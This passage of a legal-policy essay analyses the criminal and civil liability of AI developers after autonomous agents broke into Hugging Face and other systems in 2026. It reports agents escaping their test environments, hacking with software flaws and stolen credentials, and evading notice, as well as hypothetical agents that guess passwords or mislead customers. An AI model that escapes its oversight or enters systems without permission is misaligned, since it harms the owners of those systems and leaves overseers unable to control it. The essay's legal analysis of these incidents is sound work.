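Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), written two days after OpenAI's disclosure, concluded that the intention required by section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act seemed to be missing. The law firm asked whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage. The section 3 offence would not fill the gap, because it requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI knew of the access to Hugging Face while it was happening. The Act's most serious offence, which covers attacks that threaten lives or national security, requires the same knowledge.

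The Act comes closer to punishing risk-taking in its offence of supplying hacking tools, which a supplier commits if they believe that others are likely to use the tool for hacking. A developer that sold a model without safeguards to a known criminal gang could be guilty, as could a company whose senior manager approved the sale. But the tool must be for use in a hacking offence, and an agent that breaks out of its maker's own test commits no offence. The developer is therefore at greater risk of liability when customers misuse an agent than when the agent acts unasked.

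The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires states to punish intentional access that bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The agents' use of software flaws and stolen credentials would meet the conduct element. The directive leaves the meaning of intention largely to national law. In Germany and the Netherlands, where knowingly accepting a risk can count as intention, a prosecutor could use Kajunju's argument almost unchanged, whereas an American prosecutor would struggle to prove intentional access with the same evidence.

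Precautions such as the barriers OpenAI added in July therefore help a company defend against the charge itself in those two countries. They matter much less under the CFAA, because a company that took no precautions still lacks the required intent.

### Washington's priorities

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Section 4 specifically mentions using AI agents to take data unlawfully when someone then uses that data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

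Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's text does not support this, because an executive order cannot add to a criminal statute and, under its own terms, this one creates no enforceable rights. It can only change how prosecutors spend their time. Its wording also suggests that it targets people who use AI as a tool, and the section's title refers to "criminal actors". The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The scheme would probably not have covered the prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

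Officials' remarks since July suggest the same. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models with intent to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation of the break-ins, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 10 that a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing later that month.

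### Florida's criminal inquiry

The only known state criminal inquiry into OpenAI began with a shooting, not hacking. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and later widened it to cover possible criminal charges. He filed a civil suit against the company on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

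The apparent theory is that a chatbot that helps a gunman abets the shooting. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty of the crime itself. The theory avoids one problem in the break-in cases, because a human committed the underlying crime. But the helper must also intend the crime to happen, and neither a chatbot nor a hacking agent can legally form that intent. Prosecutors would need an employee who knew what the user was planning and meant to help. An employee who read the conversations and did nothing would have behaved badly, but would probably not have intended a shooting.

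Uthmeier seems to see the difficulty. In September he said he would push for new laws to penalise companies whose chatbots abet crimes (Rohrer 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Later that month he asked the judge in the civil case to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

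### California's civil suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had told the public that these tests took place under strict control, and that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The state does not have to choose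 between "ignored" and "missed" in this suit, but the difference would matter in a criminal court, since ignoring a sign may be reckless and missing one is at most negligent.

California also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins. The suit gives other developers a reason to be open with the state if California chose OpenAI for withholding information, but a reason to keep quiet if it chose OpenAI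 because its incident was the most famous. The complaint supports the first explanation, but it is only California's account.

### Why the civil cases came first

Federal regulators have also started with civil powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In Europe, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It can fine companies for negligence under the AI Act, unless the Act's research exemptions cover the tests.

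The most important reason for this order of events is that civil and criminal law have different requirements for proving fault. California's unfair-competition law does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in, and the state has to show only that its case is more likely than not. A recent California statute also generally stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. In a criminal court, that autonomy is OpenAI's best defence. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. That describes negligence well, but prosecutors must prove intent to convict someone of hacking.

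Civil suits can also rest on what people said, without settling what the agents intended. If OpenAI's staff told customers that its tests were secure and constantly supervised when they were not, those statements are ordinary human acts. Cruise's only federal criminal case similarly arose from its report to a regulator. An employee who knowingly gave investigators false information about the agents would be far easier to prosecute than one who ran the test. However, California accuses OpenAI of withholding information, not of lying to investigators.

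A conviction would bring a fine and perhaps probation, probably years later, while a judge in a civil case can order changes to testing straight away. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The penalty would be about $1.75 million if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one violation, or about $42.5 million if it counted each of their roughly 17,000 actions. Either sum would matter less to a company of OpenAI's size than an order restricting its tests.

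Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it, because such a record can rebut a charge of recklessness. The record can also prove that the company knew of the risk, so it helps only if the precautions it describes were reasonable and staff took them. For now, it is more likely to matter in a civil case, where the company's care in running the tests is directly in issue.

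Criminal cases may still follow. Grand juries work in secret, so a federal investigation could be under way without any announcement. Arizona prosecutors took two and a half years to charge the operator of Uber's test car. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring charges, which would give them until July 2031 for the Hugging Face break-in.

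## 2026: new offences proposed for AI agents

Hacking offences require that a person intended to gain access, and prosecutors are unlikely to find such a person in the 2026 break-ins. Three proposals from American politicians and one from a researcher would let courts convict a company for harm that nobody there intended. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so none of the proposals could apply to past break-ins.

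| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | Fault | Who must prove care or its absence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, US Senate | Companies that build or offer a chatbot | Offering one that may draw minors into sexual conduct, or that encourages self-harm or violence | Knowledge or recklessness | Prosecution | Up to $100,000 per offence in the original text |
| Slabe's offence | Companies that develop and deploy an AI system | Harm above a threshold | Lack of reasonable care | Company | No set fine; courts could order reforms or withdrawal of a model |
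| Florida plan | Companies with practical control of an AI system | The system's part in a crime, or a loophole left open | Knowledge of the loophole; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Fines, restitution, a monitor, suspension of business |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate: operators | Companies and people who run an agent | Hacking by the agent | Recklessness | Prosecution | Criminal and civil penalties |
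| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate: developers | Companies that build an agent | Hacking by an agent without reasonable safeguards | Knew or should have known that it could hack | Prosecution | Criminal and civil penalties |

### Chatbots that harm children or help criminals

The GUARD Act has advanced furthest. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with three Democrats and another Republican as cosponsors, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. It would also ban companion chatbots for minors, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

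The bill covers software that accepts open-ended messages and produces replies its developer has not fully determined, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking website. In the original version, a company commits a crime if it designs, develops or offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot risks drawing minors into sexual conduct. A similar offence covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

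Prosecutors would not need to prove a base offence. The conduct element is the company's decision to build or offer the chatbot, not anything the chatbot writes, so courts would not have to decide whether a machine can act or intend. But under respondeat superior, prosecutors would normally still need an employee who knew of the danger or consciously ignored it. There is no compliance defence, although a company that found the danger and fixed it could argue that it was not reckless. A company that never tested its chatbot could try to argue the same because it did not know of the danger. A fine of $100,000 would have little effect on a large developer unless courts counted each child or conversation as a separate offence, and the wording better fits one offence per chatbot.

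On September 8, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making companies criminally liable when their AI chatbots aid crimes. According to *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026), the plan would cover companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. It would extend the state's rule that anyone who helps with a crime is guilty of it, and the state would judge an AI system by its words and actions. Prosecutors might then no longer need to find an employee who meant to help, which was the missing element in Uthmeier's inquiry into OpenAI.

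A human would still have to commit the underlying crime. That requirement fits the cases Uthmeier has in mind, such as the Florida State University shooting and the murders of two doctoral students at another Florida university, but it would exclude an agent that breaks into a server unasked, because there is no human criminal for it to help.

Companies could also be liable for leaving a known loophole open, which would encourage them to fix the loopholes they know about but not to look for others. Suspending a convicted company's business would be a far heavier penalty than the GUARD Act's fine, and it would also affect innocent customers. In September Uthmeier's office was still working on the plan with legislators, so its fault element and any defence could change.

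### A duty to restrain hacking agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Reports disagree about whether they have introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that they had announced plans to do so. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

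The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. Operators, roughly what earlier sections called deployers, would be criminally and civilly liable when their agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

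Hawley described the developers' duty differently, saying AI firms would be liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The difference could decide a case, because a developer that never considered whether its test was connected to the internet is not reckless but may well have lacked reasonable safeguards.

If the version with reasonable safeguards had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI could not have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. The trial would have been about its safeguards: the barriers it added between July 5 and 7, the June advice to let a suspicious run continue, and the week in which nobody noticed the break-in. Anthropic would have had to explain why nobody checked the internet connection. In both cases the prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt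 that the safeguards were inadequate.

The bill removes the need for a human hacker without a separate base offence. The agent's conduct counts as the hacking, and the company's failure as the fault. The words "should have known" matter most for testing, because a developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant of what its agents can do. Operators would keep that protection, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The wording on operators suggests that they might have to know what their agent was likely to do, which would make convictions harder.

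Several senators at the September 30 hearing argued that criminal and civil liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Most Republicans on the subcommittee put more weight on competition with China.

### Failing to prevent harm by an AI system

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for a general offence, which adapts the UK's failure-to-prevent offences to AI. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia.

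The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could be liable even if it had never released the system. The defendant would be acquitted if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially helping with, such harm.

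Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's proposal that courts treat a company's AI as its employee, for three reasons. Respondeat superior ignores the company's precautions when deciding guilt. Diamantis would also have courts infer a state of mind from patterns of harm, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. If the offence depends on harm, prosecutors do not have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a crime written for people.

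The objection about precautions is the strongest. Under Diamantis's rule, a warranty firm that had cut its agent's false statements to almost none could still be guilty of fraud, whereas Slabe's defence would acquit it. But dropping the base offence has a drawback as well as an advantage, because much serious harm is lawful even when a person causes it. A hospital's agent might recommend a sensible treatment that kills a patient, or a shop's agent might cut prices until a rival goes bankrupt. On Slabe's two elements alone, each company would have to prove its innocence. Legislators would need to specify which kinds of harm count, as well as how much.

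The offence gives a company good reason to test its systems, because test results that led to changes would be its best evidence. It gives less reason to report, because Slabe's defence concerns precautions against harm and not what the company does afterwards. A company that found an old break-in nobody else had noticed, as Anthropic did in its records, would risk prosecution by disclosing it. Legislators could reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly, similar to Arlen and Kraakman's discount.

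### The warranty firm under the new proposals

The warranty firm's agent misled 4,000 customers, who paid £1.2 million in total. Under Slabe's offence, the trial would be about the firm's precautions as a whole, so the prosecution would not need to prove that C, the head of sales, was dishonest, or combine what A, B and C knew. Because the test results were ignored and human review was switched off, the firm would have very little chance of proving due diligence.

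The threshold could still exclude the case. Customers paid £1.2 million, but they may have lost less, since the warranty did cover some faults. If each warranty was worth £200 rather than the £300 charged, the total loss was £400,000, and a threshold of £500,000 would exclude the case. A threshold of £1,000 per victim would exclude it whichever way the court measured the loss. Faulty sales agents typically cause small losses to many people, so legislators who wanted to cover such losses would have to let prosecutors add them up.

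Slabe's offence also depends on who built the agent, because it applies to a company that "developed and deployed" the system. The firm did both if it built the agent itself, but only deployed it if it rented the agent from a supplier that developed it and released it to customers. In that case the supplier would have to defend its precautions even though the firm switched off the review, and the firm would not be a defendant. Changing "and" to "or" would solve this problem but would extend the offence to every business that uses an agent.

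The Hawley and Murphy bill would not cover the misleading chats, because lying to customers is not hacking. It might apply in the variation where the agent uses passwords it finds online to enter a rival's customer database. Before the rival complains, the firm is probably not reckless, because C warned about overstated cover, not break-ins. The agent's developer would be at greater risk of liability, because it should have known that an agent able to find and use passwords could hack. The developer would need to show the court what it had done to prevent this. The GUARD Act would not apply to either version, and Florida's plan would apply only if a human had committed a crime.

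### Who should prove that the company was careful

Slabe calls the proposed offence, in substance, a negligence offence with a reversed burden of proof. If jurors thought it equally likely that a developer had or had not taken reasonable care, they would normally have to acquit, but under this offence they would have to convict. Critics can fairly object that this departs from the presumption of innocence. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards.

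The reply has some support in American law, but not from *United States v. Park*, the supermarket case Slabe relies on. Under *Park*, an officer who claimed to have been powerless only had to produce some evidence of it, and the government still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. *Patterson v. New York* (1977) gives the reply more support. The Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove the defence of extreme emotional disturbance, because the defence did not contradict anything the prosecution had to prove. Slabe's offence passes that test as drafted, since carelessness is not one of its two elements. But the Court also said that legislators could redefine crimes this way only within limits, and a judge might think that moving the whole question of fault into the defence goes too far.

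British courts ask whether reversing the burden of proof is a proportionate limit on the presumption of innocence. In 2001 the House of Lords read a drugs statute so that the defendant only had to raise evidence of not knowing what a bag contained. A year later the Court of Appeal upheld a full reversal in workplace-safety cases, reasoning that employers choose to run a business that creates risks and know what precautions they took. It also noted that those offences carried less moral disgrace than ordinary crimes and, at the time, no prison sentence.

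That last point is a problem for Slabe, who wants the offence because a conviction expresses condemnation. The stronger the condemnation, the harder it is to justify convicting a company that may have been careful. Slabe argues similarly against strict criminal liability, saying that convicting a company that could show it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation.

Under a compromise, the company would have to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to prove they were unreasonable. The company would still have to open its records to the court. Prosecutors would lose close cases, but not one where the defence was as weak as the warranty firm's.

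### Strict liability in civil courts

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rely on civil law. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated like keeping wild animals, an activity so dangerous that whoever does it must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

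Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what reasonable care is, and nobody has to reverse the burden of proof. Strict liability also makes developers pay for harm that occurs despite good precautions, which Slabe's defence does not. If paying for that harm makes an agent unprofitable, its developer has a reason to run it less.

The weakness of civil liability is that someone has to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins. A near miss that causes no loss produces no damages, although Weil has also proposed punitive damages for smaller harms that reveal a risk of much larger ones. A developer also cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

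Several politicians prefer civil liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also sponsors, would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let the federal government, states and private parties sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified to Hawley's subcommittee, suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. The White House also says it favours lawsuits over new rules, though it has mainly argued that existing liability law is enough.

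The two approaches are compatible, and Slabe accepts strict civil liability for some AI harms. Combining them would come close to the design Arlen and Kraakman recommended for corporate crime. Every developer would pay for the harm its agents caused, and careless developers would also face a criminal penalty. Victims who never learn whose agent harmed them would still get no compensation, so the combination would need a duty to report.

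### What counts as reasonable

Both Slabe's defence and the developers' duty in the Hawley and Murphy bill depend on what is reasonable, and there are no settled standards for controlling AI agents. So a developer might not know in advance whether a jury would find its precautions reasonable.

Courts have handled this before by considering which precautions were available, not only which were usual. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company was held liable for losing barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though carrying them was not yet a general custom. Checking whether a test can reach the internet is a similarly easy and obvious precaution. A court could also consider the companies' own promises. On September 29 AI executives signed a White House commitment that calls for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it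 "morally binding". It is not legally binding, but prosecutors could still cite it as evidence of what the industry considers proper.

It is harder to say how many hours of testing are enough or how good a monitor must be. Official guidance would help, as it does for the UK fraud offence. Legislators could also limit the offence to conduct that falls far below a reasonable standard, as in the UK's corporate manslaughter offence. That would leave most disputed safety judgements to regulators and civil courts.

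Companies may respond to guidance by producing the documents it lists and changing little else. The banks and contractors in earlier cases also had compliance policies. Superficial compliance may be easier to detect with agents, because an investigator can test a safeguard directly, whereas a jury cannot rerun an ethics training session to see whether it would have stopped a salesman from paying a bribe. If a company says its monitor stops unauthorised logins, an expert can attempt 100 and count how many it stops. If it stops only 12, the written policy is little evidence of a working safeguard.

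### Open models and small businesses

Open-weight models raise a different problem because anyone can download and run them. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer watch for misuse or shut off a customer, as it can when it sells access, and users can remove the safeguards. 葉 mentions that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to provide dangerous information about attacks and biological weapons.

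Slabe's offence counts public release as deployment, so an open-weight developer would be liable for harm caused by copies it can no longer control. Its only defence would be what it did before release, for example testing how easily someone could strip out the safeguards and withholding a model that could then attack hospitals. That may be the right standard for the most dangerous models, but for ordinary ones it could discourage releases that other companies use to study and defend their systems. For that reason, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. Legislators could limit the duty to what the developer could foresee and do at the time of release, and leave later users responsible for the changes they make. Foreign developers would be harder to prosecute, so a strict rule might mainly restrain domestic ones.

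Small deployers have the opposite difficulty, because they control how they use an agent but usually know little about how it works. Suppose a dental practice with six staff rents an agent to chase unpaid bills, and the agent guesses a patient's password. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, the practice would be liable only if it was reckless, which it probably wasn't if it relied on the supplier's assurances. If Slabe's offence covered deployers as well, the practice would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. The UK fraud offence exempts companies below its size thresholds, but a size threshold would also exempt a developer with few staff and a very capable model. It would be better to base the threshold for developers on what their agents can do. A dental practice should only have to keep the supplier's safeguards switched on and stop the agent when something goes wrong.
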